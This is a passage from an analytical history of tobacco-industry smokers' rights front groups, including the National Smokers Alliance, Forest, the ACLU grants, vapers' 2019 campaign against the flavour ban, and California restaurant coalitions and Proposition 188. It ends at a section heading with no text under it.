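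Philip Morris's $42 million works out at $14 for each of the 3 million members, more than the $10 a member would have paid for a year. This is the free-rider problem again, since smokers would sign a form in a bar but hardly any would pay for a cause that other people were already funding. The company may not have minded much, because it got a very large mailing list. Reynolds already had something similar in its marketing database, but the people on Philip Morris's list had agreed to be called members, so the alliance could claim to speak for them.

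### What the alliance asked of its members

In one mailing, the alliance asked hundreds of thousands of smokers to write to OSHA opposing its proposed workplace rule. The alliance described the rule, in capital letters, as a ban on smoking anywhere people worked. Some of the comments the industry solicited must have come from alliance members, but it is unclear how many.

The newsletter encouraged members to object if their employer planned a smoking ban, and to look up their state's laws on individual rights. It called opponents "'Anti' America", a pun on "anti-smoking". Members could call the free number to find out which politicians or officials to write to that week. The alliance also promoted "Enough is Enough", a campaign run by Roger Ailes's communications firm that covered the industry's full range of policy positions.

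In the March 1994 outline, Burson-Marsteller made more ambitious suggestions. It proposed that the alliance form a political action committee and "defeat someone" in Congress, ask smokers to help pay for lawsuits, and get members across the country to call talk radio programmes about the cigarette tax in a single week. It also proposed that the alliance fund a survey "with favorable results". The outline isn't evidence that the alliance adopted these suggestions.

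Burson-Marsteller also proposed advertisements and a telephone campaign to send customers away from Taco Bell, a fast-food chain that had chosen to go smoke-free. This conflicted with the alliance's stated support for business owners who wanted to make their own decisions without government interference. Smokers are free to eat somewhere else, but Burson-Marsteller clearly objected to the smoking ban itself, whoever had decided on it.

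California was a harder test for the alliance's members. In 1994 the state's voters had rejected Proposition 188, a ballot measure that Philip Morris backed. A state ban on smoking in bars took effect on 1 January 1998, and within weeks the lower house of the legislature voted to lift it. Auxier argued the alliance's case in *Bars, Bans & Business* (Olney, 1998), a Los Angeles radio broadcast that also featured a representative of the American Heart Association. The ban survived, and at the end of the year the alliance was still campaigning to repeal it.

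The alliance said that 300,000 of its members lived in California, but its press release that December did not mention anything those members had done. The release covered lost trade, patchy enforcement and court rulings, and cited a state survey in which 52.5% of owners and employees of "stand-alone" bars admitted they were not complying. Hotel Online also carried a survey of bar customers from earlier that year. Only 26% of the customers smoked, 59% supported the ban, and 75% of the smokers said they were obeying it. The two surveys measured different things, but bar owners and employees seem to have resisted the law more than customers who smoked.

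The alliance also used smokers as spokespeople, and any organisation that does so risks having one fall ill and turn against it. In 1996 it enlisted Morton Downey Jr., a well-known talk show host, to attract members. Downey then developed lung cancer, held a press conference and described the alliance as a front for the industry.

*Consent and counter-mobilization* (Givel, 2007) concludes that the alliance's efforts to weaken tobacco regulation and taxes were "effective only for some campaigns". Givel describes its method as ordinary lobbying combined with the "engineering of consent", an approach associated with the publicist Edward Bernays, in which specialists shape public opinion until it supports what the client wants. Fallin and colleagues are more negative, calling smokers' rights groups in general "ineffectual", but their verdict is mostly about local smoke-free laws. The two verdicts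 may be compatible, since an organisation with $10 million a year can lobby and advertise even if its members do nothing.

### The break with Philip Morris

In 1998 Senator John McCain sponsored a bill that would have raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by $1.10. The alliance ran advertisements against it. In May the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids responded with its own ad, announced in *New Ad Challenges False Tobacco Ad Campaign* (1998), and called the alliance a tobacco industry front group. By then, the alliance's opponents could use its funding against it. The bill died, but the cigarette companies were also fighting it, so it is uncertain how much the alliance contributed.

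The alliance then filed an ethics complaint against McCain. In July 1999 Philip Morris announced that it would stop funding the group. The company's motives are unclear, but it had a great deal of business before Congress and good reason not to be associated with a personal attack on a senior senator. On 16 July Humber wrote to Lorillard to ask for money.

By February 2000 all three cigarette companies had withdrawn their support for the alliance, according to California Healthline's *John McCain*. McCain was now running for president, and the alliance planned to spend about $25,000 on advertisements against him in Virginia, after a similar campaign in South Carolina. The companies disavowed any connection with the advertisements. McCain said he was "honored" by the attacks and hoped the alliance would spend more.

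The alliance's leaders were not simply taking orders, at least by the end. They continued a campaign after Philip Morris, their main sponsor, had left over that kind of conduct. A public disavowal alone might have been for show, but the alliance also lost the company's money. Funding the alliance had not given Philip Morris complete control over it, and any company that funds a front group runs the same risk, since the people it hires may come to believe in the cause or want to keep the organisation alive.

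The alliance had never been financially independent, though. In January 2001 its board voted to dissolve it. Humber insisted that it was "neither out of money nor ... defeated", and said that such disputes were now settled in the courts rather than through the political process. He also said that carrying on would mean "a massive diversion of energy and resources to fundraising". If one in ten of the 3 million members had paid the $10 dues, the alliance would have had $3 million a year, more than enough for an office and a newsletter. Humber, who knew the membership better than anyone, evidently did not expect that many to pay. The alliance gave some of its remaining assets to the Center for Individual Freedom, a broader advocacy group.

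### Laws protecting smokers' jobs

The most lasting success of "smokers' rights" was a set of state laws that bar employers from rejecting job applicants or firing employees for smoking off duty. According to *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* (Patel and Schmidt, 2017), 29 states and the District of Columbia had such laws as of January 2015. There was no federal equivalent. Legislatures passed 28 of these laws between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, so the alliance, which began working nationally only in 1994, deserves little credit for them.

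The companies played a larger part. In New Hampshire, the bill's sponsor said that a Philip Morris lobbyist, a former Speaker of the state's House, had brought it forward. New Jersey, where Reynolds had planned its telephone campaign for such a bill, is also among the 29.

The Tobacco Institute meanwhile tried to get similar protection from the federal Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* describes a 1992 plan to pay a consultant named Fox $200,000 for seminars on employment law, articles and media tours. Fox was to argue that employers might *perceive* smokers as disabled. The Institute avoided saying that smokers actually were disabled, because it would then have had to accept that smoking could be called an addiction. Fox reported that a client with over 70,000 employees had dropped its restriction on hiring smokers, but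 Fox was being paid by the Institute and had a reason to report success. Patel and Schmidt write that courts do not seem to have accepted the disability argument.

The industry's most useful ally on employment was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had about 300,000 members. Mintz (1993) reported in *Allies* that Philip Morris had given the ACLU $500,000 between 1987 and 1992. Ira Glasser, the ACLU's executive director, had asked for the money. Most of it came as annual grants of $75,000, later $85,000, and another $30,000 went to the ACLU's AIDS project. The ACLU had not told its members about the grants, even though it was also opposing tobacco advertising restrictions in Congress.

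Mintz was a critic of the tobacco industry, and several anti-smoking organisations endorsed his report, but he found "no trace" of financial impropriety. The ACLU had started opposing the advertising restrictions in 1986, the year before the first grant, and Mintz attributed this to an absolute view of free speech. Glasser said the ACLU's chief spokesman on tobacco in Congress did not know about the grants. The money was less than half of one percent of the ACLU's revenue in 1990.

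Mintz later acknowledged in Nieman Reports' *The ACLU and the Tobacco Companies* that that percentage was misleading. Internal files copied by John Fahs, a former ACLU employee, showed that Philip Morris gave "only earmarked money for workplace rights". The money supported a small task force under Lewis Maltby, which, according to Fahs, got over 90% of its budget from Philip Morris and Reynolds. Institute for Public Accuracy's *Full Disclosure Urged for ACLU's Ties With Tobacco Firms* puts the tobacco companies' total contributions since 1987 at more than $1 million.

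Philip Morris agreed to pay $25,000 towards a privacy campaign in Vermont, and Maltby's office sent it the bill for an $11,000 opinion poll in Oklahoma. Maltby also travelled to North Carolina to learn Reynolds's lobbying priorities from five of its executives, according to Fahs. Melvin Wulf, a former legal director of the ACLU, called the workplace-rights justification "a sham". Glasser denied any quid pro quo.

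The ACLU's reasons did not depend on tobacco money, however. It held that people may live as they choose "so long as we do not infringe the rights of others". Smoking at home does not expose colleagues to smoke, and an employer who could forbid it could also forbid fatty food. The same principle made it hard for the ACLU to defend smoking at work. In an internal memo, Maltby wrote that Philip Morris "would clearly love" the ACLU to support smoking in workplaces where it did not expose others. He noted that the ACLU had already taken "a great deal of heat" for its existing position, and he expected a far worse reaction to a broader one.

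The grants most likely paid for more campaigning on a view the ACLU already held. Cherner disagrees, saying the ACLU also began to oppose smoke-free workplace laws once it was seeking industry money. Either way, the alliance was cheap for Philip Morris, which gave the ACLU half a million dollars over six years, about what it spent on the National Smokers Alliance every two and a half weeks.

People with no sympathy for the industry also make a respectable case for the laws. Patel and Schmidt criticise the lobbying but support the laws as a matter of fairness, because refusing to hire smokers does the most harm to people who already have trouble finding work. About 45% of unemployed Americans smoked, compared with 28% of those in full-time jobs.

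Yet these laws did little about the companies' main worry, which was where people could smoke. They generally protect smoking outside work and leave employers free to forbid it on the premises. Kentucky's law lists smokers alongside groups defined by race, religion and sex, but only as long as the employee "complies with any workplace policy concerning smoking". A Kentucky employer could therefore ban smoking throughout its buildings, the policy that Philip Morris's analysts had expected to hurt sales most. Many of the laws also have exceptions, such as for firefighters or for cancer charities that do not want to employ smokers, and only seven states covered every employee.

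## Smokers' groups outside the United States, and the vapers who organised later

Cigarette companies also tried smokers' groups in many other countries, with different leaders and under different laws, and few smokers joined there either. The way Reynolds and Philip Morris ran the American groups may therefore not explain why those groups stayed small.

In *'We will speak as the smoker'*, Elizabeth Smith and Ruth Malone (2007) used about 1,100 internal company documents to show that the industry had created or planned smokers' rights groups in at least 26 countries since 1979. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Forest*, the companies typically wanted such groups to prolong the dispute over second-hand smoke, counter health campaigners, and shift the argument from the industry to smokers. The figure of 26 includes groups that were only planned, but it could also be too low because the archives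 come mainly from companies that American courts could reach.

Philip Morris and Burson-Marsteller planned a network of smokers' groups across Europe, which included a Swedish group described in SourceWatch's *Smokepeace*. Other groups appeared when a particular law was coming. Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Tobacco industry front groups in Canada* notes that the Canadian Smokers' Freedom Society started in 1986, around the time a non-smokers' health bill reached the federal parliament. It was defunct by April 2000, when a new group, the Association for the Respect of Smokers' Rights, appeared in Montreal and criticised a government plan for better health information on cigarette packs. The association's representatives denied receiving tobacco money when journalists pressed them about it.

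### How the companies controlled Forest

The British group Forest, short for "Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco", has lasted 47 years. Forest says that Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, a retired air chief marshal, founded it in 1979 after someone told him to put out his pipe at Reading station. Tobacco Tactics' *History of Forest* adds that he had written to British American Tobacco in 1978 to ask for a paid position running a smokers' consumer association. The company's staff told him the industry had been considering something similar. Both accounts could be true, since he could have had a real grievance and also wanted a paid position.

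Foxley-Norris hoped that members would eventually pay for the group, while the manufacturers covered the start-up costs. But an advertising campaign to attract members cost £70 per recruit, or about £260 in 2011 prices. A drive to recruit people who worked in the tobacco industry also failed. Retailers earned part of their income from cigarettes, but Smith and Malone report that only four of the 10,000 asked to join did so.

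By 1981 Forest was more or less inactive, and the companies considered letting it close. They worried that opponents would treat its collapse as proof that the public had turned against smoking, so they offered new money on condition that Forest restructure and replace its chief executive. The manufacturers' joint body, the Tobacco Advisory Council, recommended a public relations agency called Good Relations and planned to guide the agency's work with Forest almost daily. The council's minutes record plans for the agency to write the job specification for Forest's first director, Stephen Eyres. Once he had the job, the agency briefed him and prepared answers for him on critical issues.

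The council's members agreed that Forest needed a good deal of independence, but that this "would ultimately be controlled by the industry's funding". They did not want it to take up issues other than smoking without their consent. For years afterwards, Forest sent the companies detailed monthly reports on its activities and spending. It now says that tobacco companies neither appoint its staff nor formally direct its operations, which is hard to reconcile with how it got its first director. As evidence of independence, it has pointed out that it lost one company's support because of a campaign against the customs service in 2001. This shows that Forest could defy a funder, but also that it risked losing support when it did.

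The companies probably did not have to give many orders. Eyres came from the Freedom Association, a right-wing pressure group, and his successor, Chris Tame, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. Men like these already opposed smoking restrictions and would say things a manufacturer's lawyers would not allow. A 1983 document linked Forest's success to its becoming "an aggressive and intemperate adversary", on the theory that editors and policymakers would pay more attention to extreme language. A cigarette company could sound moderate by comparison. In the 1990s Forest accused health campaigners and doctors of "verbal terrorism".

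Forest didn't need members to do this job, and its accounts suggest that it had almost none. In January 2000 its director, Simon Clark, told a House of Commons committee that tobacco companies provided 96% of its £250,000 budget. Everyone else gave about £10,000, in a country with millions of smokers. In 2012, when the government was consulting on plain packaging for cigarettes, Forest's income reached £346,000, nearly double the figure for 2010. The increase came from tobacco companies, which saw a threat to their brands and provided about £330,000 that year. Other sources still supplied only about £16,000.

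Smith and Malone found that tobacco companies in other countries also controlled smokers' groups through their leaders and budgets. Denmark's Hen-Ry, for example, depended on the industry. Its name, short for the Danish for "considerate smokers", suggests a much gentler approach than Forest's, but neither approach produced a mass movement.

### Why so few smokers joined

In an Italian survey that Smith and Malone cite, 72.2% of smokers wanted more regulation of smoking and only 1.7% said they would join a smokers' group. That is still 170,000 people for every ten million smokers, but most of them would probably not have joined. The share is more than 40 times what Reynolds had enrolled among smokers in South Carolina, counting associates.

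Smith and Malone's explanation is that the companies gave smokers two incompatible pictures of themselves. Advertising sold smoking as attractive and relaxing, while the smokers' groups asked people to see themselves as outcasts persecuted by officials and neighbours. Someone who smoked partly because it seemed glamorous or relaxing would have had little wish to spend an evening hearing how badly society treated smokers. Joining would also have meant turning a habit into a public identity.

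This is probably partly right. It fits the fact that Reynolds held meetings with a videotape about a persecuted minority, while the National Smokers Alliance collected far more names by approaching people who were enjoying themselves in bars. But signing a form in a bar was much easier than attending a monthly meeting, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to image and how much to effort.

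Britain banned most tobacco advertising in 2003. If advertising had been the main obstacle, Forest should gradually have found it easier to attract paying supporters, but nine years later it still got about 95% of its income from tobacco companies. This is a rough test, since people may still have remembered the old advertisements and cigarette packs still carried branding, but it counts somewhat against the theory.

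The example of other drug users also suggests that an outcast identity does not by itself prevent people from organising. Heroin users are much more clearly outcasts than smokers are, yet Martinet, Bohadana and Fagerström (2007), in *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction*, observe that users of other drugs are fairly well represented in the organisations that deal with their addictions, whereas smokers had no structured lobby apart from the industry's own. The difference may be that drug users' organisations could ask for things their members urgently needed, such as clean needles. Martinet and colleagues had no obvious reason to play down any independent smokers' movement, because they wanted smokers to have a voice and hoped they would support less harmful products such as snus, a Swedish oral tobacco.

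They attribute smokers' absence partly to ambivalence. Smokers usually know they are dependent on tobacco, but often like to think they smoke by choice. Most will eventually try to quit, and most of those attempts will fail. This suggests a simpler explanation for the empty meetings: many smokers did not want to be smokers. Someone who hopes to quit soon has little reason to defend smoking in restaurants, and may even be grateful for a rule that makes quitting easier.

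Many smokers also supported the laws. In the Italian survey, nearly three-quarters of smokers asked for more regulation, which explains their lack of interest in joining a smokers' group. Of the 27.8% who did not ask for more, at most about one in 16 said they would join. The conflict between images, the wish to quit and the free-rider problem can help explain why the other 15 would not. But support for regulation probably mattered most, and the groups could not have overcome it by changing their style.

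### What small groups won

Smokers' groups with few members could still take part in policymaking. Smith and Malone report that groups in the Nordic countries obtained seats in official consultations on smoking policy. Ministries that consult the public want to hear from each side and seldom check how many members an organisation has, so a group that says it speaks for smokers has an obvious claim to a seat if it is the only one.

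Smith and Malone say the groups also succeeded in getting the German airline Lufthansa to reverse a smoking ban. Like the restaurant owners whom the National Smokers Alliance hoped to impress with stickers, an airline has to guess how many customers a vocal group represents, and it may give way if competitors still allow smoking. Lufthansa, like other airlines, later banned smoking.

The influence a smokers' group gained from a consultation seat is hard to separate from that of the rest of the industry. *Towards Tobacco-Free Generation*, a review of Nordic policy, concludes that the tobacco industry's influence on Danish policymakers and the public contributed significantly to the country's slow progress on tobacco control. Hen-Ry may have added to that influence, but Denmark also had its own cigar and pipe-tobacco makers. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking in jurisdictions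 with robust infrastructure* cites the researcher Saebo, who says that in Norway smokers' views have gradually disappeared from debate on structural measures and hardly feature in the government's consultation papers. Saebo regards this as a failure of democratic representation. Once the industry's groups had gone or lost their standing, smokers had few other organisations to speak for them.

Forest's main achievement was publicity, and some of its supporters were clearly sincere. In 2005 the painter David Hockney appeared on BBC television with a poster reading "Death awaits you even if you don't smoke", then went to a Forest event at the Labour Party conference. National newspapers covered the visit, but England's smoking ban still took effect in 2007. Forest later said that 235,000 people had signed a petition against plain packaging. Critics questioned whether the signatures were genuine,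 and Parliament approved plain packaging in 2015.

### Forest and the generational smoking ban

Forest's latest campaign opposed the UK's Tobacco and Vapes Bill, which bans shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The group relied heavily on opinion polls. Forest's *News and Events* (2025), its October newsletter, reported that only 42% of more than 2,000 adults thought the bill important, ranking it ninth out of ten government bills. The newsletter also advertised a meeting at the Conservative Party conference with a member of parliament who had sat on the committee examining the bill. Forest was holding it with the TaxPayers' Alliance, a low-tax campaign group, much as Reynolds had turned to anti-tax organisations in the 1990s.

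In February 2026 Clark wrote to members of the House of Lords, asking them to raise the age of sale to 21 instead of introducing the generational ban. The letter, quoted in Asian Trader's *Peers urged to reject generational smoking ban*, said Forest opposed any age limit above 18 "in principle" but recognised "the political reality". Clark wrote that 58% of the public preferred an alternative to the generational ban. This figure combines the 25% who wanted to keep the age at 18 with the 33% who wanted 21. The generational ban was the most popular of the three options, at 35%, and 68% wanted to raise the age above 18 by one method or the other.

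ASH's *The Smokefree Generation* also gives 68%, but for public support in England for the generational ban itself, with 13% opposed. ASH campaigned for the bill and Forest against it, and people are more likely to support a policy if they aren't offered a milder one. ASH also reports that 52% of smokers supported the rising age of sale and 24% opposed it. This is limited evidence of smokers' attitudes to restrictions, because everyone old enough to buy cigarettes legally when the law passed can go on buying them. Forest was asking smokers to defend the future purchases of people who were then 17 or younger.

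The Lords rejected the age-21 amendment by 246 votes to 78, according to ASH's *House of Lords vote to support landmark legislation*, and the bill became law on 29 April 2026. The first people it affects turn 18 in January 2027. A change of government may still give Forest what it wants, because Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, has promised to repeal the ban. He gave the burden on shopkeepers and the growth of illegal trade as his reasons, according to Asian Trader's *Reform UK would scrap generational smoking ban, Farage says*.

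Forest was also a small part of the opposition. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of written submissions by tobacco and nicotine interests, identifies 33 organisations, of which eight were manufacturers, eight retailers and one a smokers' rights group. Forest still says openly that tobacco companies fund it. It named Imperial Tobacco and Gallaher as donors in its submission to Parliament, although since February 2024 its website has said only that most of its money comes from "UK-based tobacco companies".

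### "We Vape, We Vote"

Vapers, who inhale vapour from a heated liquid that usually contains nicotine, were much more willing to act than smokers. In September 2019 President Trump announced that his administration would ban most flavoured e-cigarettes. Teenage vaping was rising, and doctors had linked an outbreak of serious lung injuries to vaping but could not yet fully explain it. The first lady attended the announcement, and health groups praised it.

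Vapers reacted immediately. The Consumer Advocates for Smoke-free Alternatives Association (CASAA), a vapers' organisation, began a campaign of calls and emails to the White House. Vaping360, a trade news site, reports that people who made YouTube videos about vaping sent their followers to Twitter, where the hashtag #WeVapeWeVote became so common that critics took the people posting it for bots. KFF Health News' *'We Vape, We Vote'* describes vapers using the same slogan on the White House comment line and on the steps of state legislatures. In October, some held up signs outside a Trump rally in Dallas.

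The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2019) reports that John McLaughlin, a Trump campaign pollster, arranged a survey of vapers in closely fought states for the Vapor Technology Association, an industry body. The results suggested that Trump would lose support if there were a ban, and they circulated among senior officials and reached his campaign manager, Brad Parscale. Parscale also had internal polling from late October with similar results, according to The Day's *Why Trump pulled back from ban on e-cigarette flavors*. Paul Blair of Americans for Tax Reform told White House officials that suburban parents would not decide their vote on flavours but angry vapers might. The group's president had opposed New Jersey's tobacco tax in 1996 at the request of Reynolds's contractor.

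On 4 November, the night before a planned press conference, Trump refused to sign the decision, according to newspaper accounts collected in KFF Health News' *Once upon a time everything seemed ready to go*. Vapers held their big Washington rally five days later, so it may have confirmed his refusal but cannot have caused it. McDonald's *White House Rally* (2019) describes the president's helicopter passing over the crowd on its way to a football game.

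The earlier protests probably contributed. Talking Points Memo's *Ignoring Familial Pressure*, drawing on the Washington Post, says that the social media campaign and the protesters at Trump's rally had shaken him. In 6abc's *President Trump backing off banning vaping flavors popular with teens* (2019), an Associated Press story, two officials said he had come to fear losing voters whom the ban would affect "financially or otherwise", so jobs were part of his concern. One adviser instead told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the president was overwhelmed by other matters, including the impeachment hearings. That might explain a delay, but not his refusal to sign a document that was ready.

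The threat was believable, though far from certain. Trump had won Michigan in 2016 by fewer than 11,000 votes. About 4.5% of American adults vaped in 2019, which would be roughly 350,000 people in that state. If a third of them had voted for Trump, about one in 11 of those voters would have had to stay at home to cancel his margin. Telling a pollster that you will abandon a president over flavours is easier than doing it a year later, and the people who commissioned these polls wanted alarming results. But Trump's campaign manager took the risk seriously, which was enough to make the threat effective.

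Vapers won only part of what they wanted. In January 2020 the administration ordered fruit and mint cartridges off the market, but exempted menthol cartridges and the bottled liquids that vape shops sold for refillable devices. From 2021 the FDA refused hundreds of thousands of applications to sell flavoured products. It made these decisions through a scientific review, which voters could influence much less easily than a president seeking re-election.

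### Self-organised vapers and industry money

The 2019 campaign involved both vapers and vaping businesses. CASAA, the YouTubers and the people who paid their own way to Washington look largely self-organised, at least compared with anything Reynolds built. The Vapor Technology Association represented businesses and used business money to commission its poll. Some participants were both users and sellers. The photograph that McDonald thought best captured the rally came from an employee of Demand Vape, a wholesaler, and Britschgi (2019), in *At D.C. Rally*, reports that activists warned of the destruction of most of their industry. KFF Health News also describes Vape PAC, a political action committee started by Mark Block, a professional political operative who had produced postcards to mobilise vapers in two congressional races.

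Larger companies were more involved in some later efforts. Tobacco Tactics' *Lobby Groups* says that the Consumer Choice Center set up and funded the World Vapers' Alliance, which appeared in 2020 and whose name suggests a federation of users. The Center has taken money from all four of the largest international tobacco companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big tobacco and right-wing US billionaires funding anti-regulation hardliners* (2017) had already found no links between either the Center or Forest's Brussels office and the consumers they claimed to represent.

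*An Analysis of Arguments Advanced via Twitter* (Lee, Hoek and colleagues, 2022) studied World Vape Day 2020, an annual campaign run by advocacy groups. Some of the groups had links to the nicotine industry, for example through grants from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International funded. *Discourses on smoke-free policies on Dutch Twitter* found apparent tobacco lobbyists, news sites and consumer groups in a single network, sharing arguments and links. An outsider would struggle to tell which accounts belonged to volunteers. The industry had created the smokers' movement, but a vapers' movement already existed, and the industry could pay for parts of it.

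### Why vapers were readier to act

Vapers had more to lose from the proposed flavour ban than most smokers had from smoking bans in restaurants. Smokers had to go outside for ten minutes, but they could still buy the same cigarettes. The flavour ban would have removed the product that many vapers used every day, and some feared they would go back to smoking without it.

Vapers also tended to be proud of vaping. Many had failed to quit cigarettes by other means and believed that flavoured e-cigarettes had saved their lives. They could talk about having escaped smoking, while smokers had to defend a habit they might well regret. This supports Smith and Malone's point that people need to like the identity a campaign offers them. It supports the ambivalence explanation at least as well, since vapers mostly wanted to keep vaping.

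Organising was also easier for vapers. Reynolds had to rent hotel rooms and find names on cigarette coupons, whereas vapers already met in specialist shops and followed the same video channels, often because they enjoyed the equipment as a hobby. Shop owners depended on vaping for their income and spoke to customers every day, so they could do much of the work that Reynolds had paid field coordinators to do. The free-rider problem still applied, and none of the evidence suggests that most vapers took any action. But posting a hashtag took little effort, and a few thousand enthusiasts could attract a lot of attention.

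It also helped that one man could cancel the ban, and that he faced an election within a year and had won several states narrowly. British vapers have lacked those advantages and had less success. The UK's ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025, and Filter's *Banning Cigarettes, Threatening Vapes* reports that many users continued to buy them illegally. For an individual vaper, that was much quicker than persuading Parliament. Mark Oates of the consumer group We Vape told Filter that the real issue with the 2026 Act was "the power it hands ministers" to restrict vaping later, rather than the bill itself.

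## Restaurants, bars and shops as opponents of smoking laws

Vape shop owners helped vapers in 2019 because a flavour ban threatened the shops' income. Cigarette companies had been trying to use the same motive since the 1980s, mostly with restaurant owners. Owners' complaints about lost trade could be especially persuasive in a small city, where the councillors might well be their customers.

### The Beverly Hills Restaurant Association

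In early 1987 the council of Beverly Hills, a small, wealthy city next to Los Angeles, proposed to ban smoking in restaurants. It had to pass the ordinance twice, and nobody publicly opposed it the first time. *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach 2000), a history of Californian smoking politics in which Glantz himself often appears, reports that between the two votes the Tobacco Institute hired a political consultant, Rudy Cole, to create the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association. The Institute's regional director told restaurant owners and the chamber of commerce what the ordinance might do to them. Cole then spoke against the measure as the association's representative, without disclosing the Institute's role. The council still passed the ordinance unanimously.

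The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the ban took effect on 3 April 1987 and that the council loosened it on 21 July. Some accounts wrongly date the ban to 1988, apparently because Barry Fogel, a restaurant owner who served as the association's president, later gave that year. The two years may have been confused because a newly elected council majority loosened the ban again in April 1988.

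The ordinance covered most of the city's 125 restaurants but exempted bars, outdoor tables and restaurants inside hotels. The association sued, and the Tobacco Institute paid its legal bills. The lawyers argued that the exemption gave hotel restaurants a monopoly on smokers, but the state Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Declines to Review Smoking Ban in Beverly Hills* (1987).

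The association had more success with owners' claim that business had fallen by 30%, which nobody in the health organisations checked. In July the council voted 5–0 to let restaurants give up to 40% of their seats to smokers, ending a full ban that had lasted less than four months. It also required walls between the sections, which owners found expensive and ugly, and the new council dropped that requirement the following spring. At least 60% of seats still had to be non-smoking, and Beverly Hills kept the strictest ordinance in California at that time.

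Owners did have some evidence of lost trade. Time magazine reported that business at Mr. Chow, a fashionable Chinese restaurant, fell by 17% at first and by 65% two nights later. The local Hamburger Hamlet lost $3,000 in sales, but the chain's branch in nearby West Hollywood gained about $3,000, roughly offsetting the loss. These figures cover only a few restaurants in the first days of a widely publicised ban.

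Several years later Glantz and Lisa Smith, an analyst who worked on tobacco prevention, looked up the city's restaurant sales in state tax records. The ban had no significant effect on them, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control*, which reproduces their chart. Glantz was a campaigner, but the figures came from the restaurants' own tax returns, where businesses have little reason to overstate their sales. A 30% fall would also have been very hard to miss, because the city's restaurants sold $135 million in 1993 and a fall that size would have removed about $10 million in a single quarter.

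A small loss is harder to rule out, because the ban covered little more than one quarter. If the city's total included hotel restaurants, smokers could also have moved from ordinary restaurants to exempt ones without changing the total. That would have hurt the people who were complaining.

SourceWatch's *Beverly Hills Restaurant Association* reproduces an account Fogel gave in 1994. "We were organized by the tobacco industry," he wrote. He said the industry had flown some members by Lear jet to Rancho Mirage, another Californian city, to testify against a similar ordinance. He regretted taking part, and pointed out that tax data showed a slight rise in sales during the ban. He had made all his own restaurants smoke-free in 1991, after learning that second-hand smoke caused cancer, and their sales had gone up. By 1994 Fogel had changed sides and was supporting a ban in New York, but he had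 little reason to invent a story that embarrassed him.

The association's members still had views of their own. By November 1988 its president was another restaurateur, Bob Spivak, who told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had "brought us together". He believed smoking sections were the future, and conceded that new customers had replaced the ones restaurants lost. An association with the same name appeared in 2007 to oppose a ban on smoking at outdoor tables, and SourceWatch traced its telephone number to Rudy Cole's home.

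### From one city to the whole state

By 1990 so many Californian communities were considering smoking laws that the industry could not keep up. Its efforts to get smokers to fight the ordinances had largely failed, so it turned to public relations firms and business coalitions, leaving local smokers' groups with what Glantz and Balbach call a "cosmetic role". Bob McAdam, who ran the Tobacco Institute's Californian operation, wrote that mobilising local businesses was its "strongest weapon".

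One of the main coalitions was the California Business and Restaurant Alliance. The Dolphin Group, a public relations firm, created it for the Tobacco Institute in about 1991, according to SourceWatch's *California Business and Restaurant Alliance*, and Philip Morris funded it. Fred Karger was chief executive of the alliance and executive vice-president of the Dolphin Group. He refused to answer a councilman's questions at a Long Beach council committee.

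These coalitions got little money from businesses. In October 1990, within a day of Sacramento County's vote for a smoke-free law, the Tobacco Institute lent $20,000 to a campaign committee that did not yet exist. The committee registered that week as Sacramentans for Fair Business Policy, and its consultant called it "a grassroots coalition of business operators and individuals". By the end of the year it had received $375,971 in cash, loans and services, of which $9,150, or 2.4%, came from outside the tobacco industry. Sacramento's Chamber of Commerce, which represented 2,600 businesses, had endorsed the recommendations behind the law.

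The coalitions could still win when a city council or county board made the decision. In Placer County, north-east of Sacramento, employees of another public relations firm held a meeting in November 1991 under the name of the Sacramento Restaurant and Merchant Association. They told local people what to say at the coming hearing, and told them to deny that the tobacco industry was helping. The supervisors rejected the ordinance 3 to 2 and passed a weaker one. In Long Beach the industry spent $87,410 on a petition to force a referendum. Faced with an election at first estimated to cost the city $500,000, the council withdrew its ordinance and wrote one the industry could accept.

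The industry also tried to end these local fights through preemption. In June 1993 the lower house of California's legislature passed a bill that would have replaced all local tobacco rules with a weak state standard, but it failed in the state Senate. Philip Morris then put nearly the same text before voters in November 1994 as Proposition 188.

According to Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues (1995), in *Undermining Popular Government*, it would have overturned about 300 local laws, along with a new state law due to make most workplaces smoke-free in January 1995 and another that made it harder for minors to buy tobacco.

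The campaign could present Proposition 188 as a restriction because its text limited smoking in restaurants, with an exception for places that met a ventilation standard, and dealt with sales to minors. A voter who did not know it would cancel stricter laws could easily have taken it for an anti-smoking measure. Philip Morris's Dolphin Group ran the campaign as "Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions", and its mailings called the proposal "tough but fair". According to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Prop. 188*, one mailing had the headline "Keep Tobacco Away From Minors" and named Philip Morris only in the fine print. California's Secretary of State had already criticised the petition drive for possibly misrepresenting what the measure would do.

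Tobacco companies spent $18.9 million on the campaign, about two-thirds of it from Philip Morris. This was 99.95% of the total. Everyone else, including the hotels and restaurants the campaign claimed to represent, contributed roughly $9,500. Health groups raised $1.3 million to oppose the measure and concentrated on telling voters who was behind it. A charitable foundation paid for advertisements that simply listed the five largest contributors on each side. After a complaint to the federal broadcasting regulator, the campaign's own commercials also had to name Philip Morris.

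The proposition lost in every county, and by 70.7% to 29.3% overall. Macdonald, Aguinaga and Glantz write in *The defeat of Philip Morris' 'California uniform tobacco control Act'* (1997) that it nearly succeeded when presented as a health measure. Given the 41-point margin, they presumably mean the period before most voters knew who was paying for it.

Of the 42 Assembly members who voted for the 1993 bill, 41 represented districts that rejected the proposition the following year. Members who supported the bill had received an average of $22,970 from the industry since 1976, compared with $5,693 for those who opposed it. Companies give money to politicians who already agree with them, so the donations may not have changed many votes. Unlike the Assembly, the public also voted after a long campaign about the measure's sponsors. But the gap between the members' votes and their districts' votes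 is large enough to suggest that the industry did better with politicians than with voters.

### What smoke-free laws did to sales

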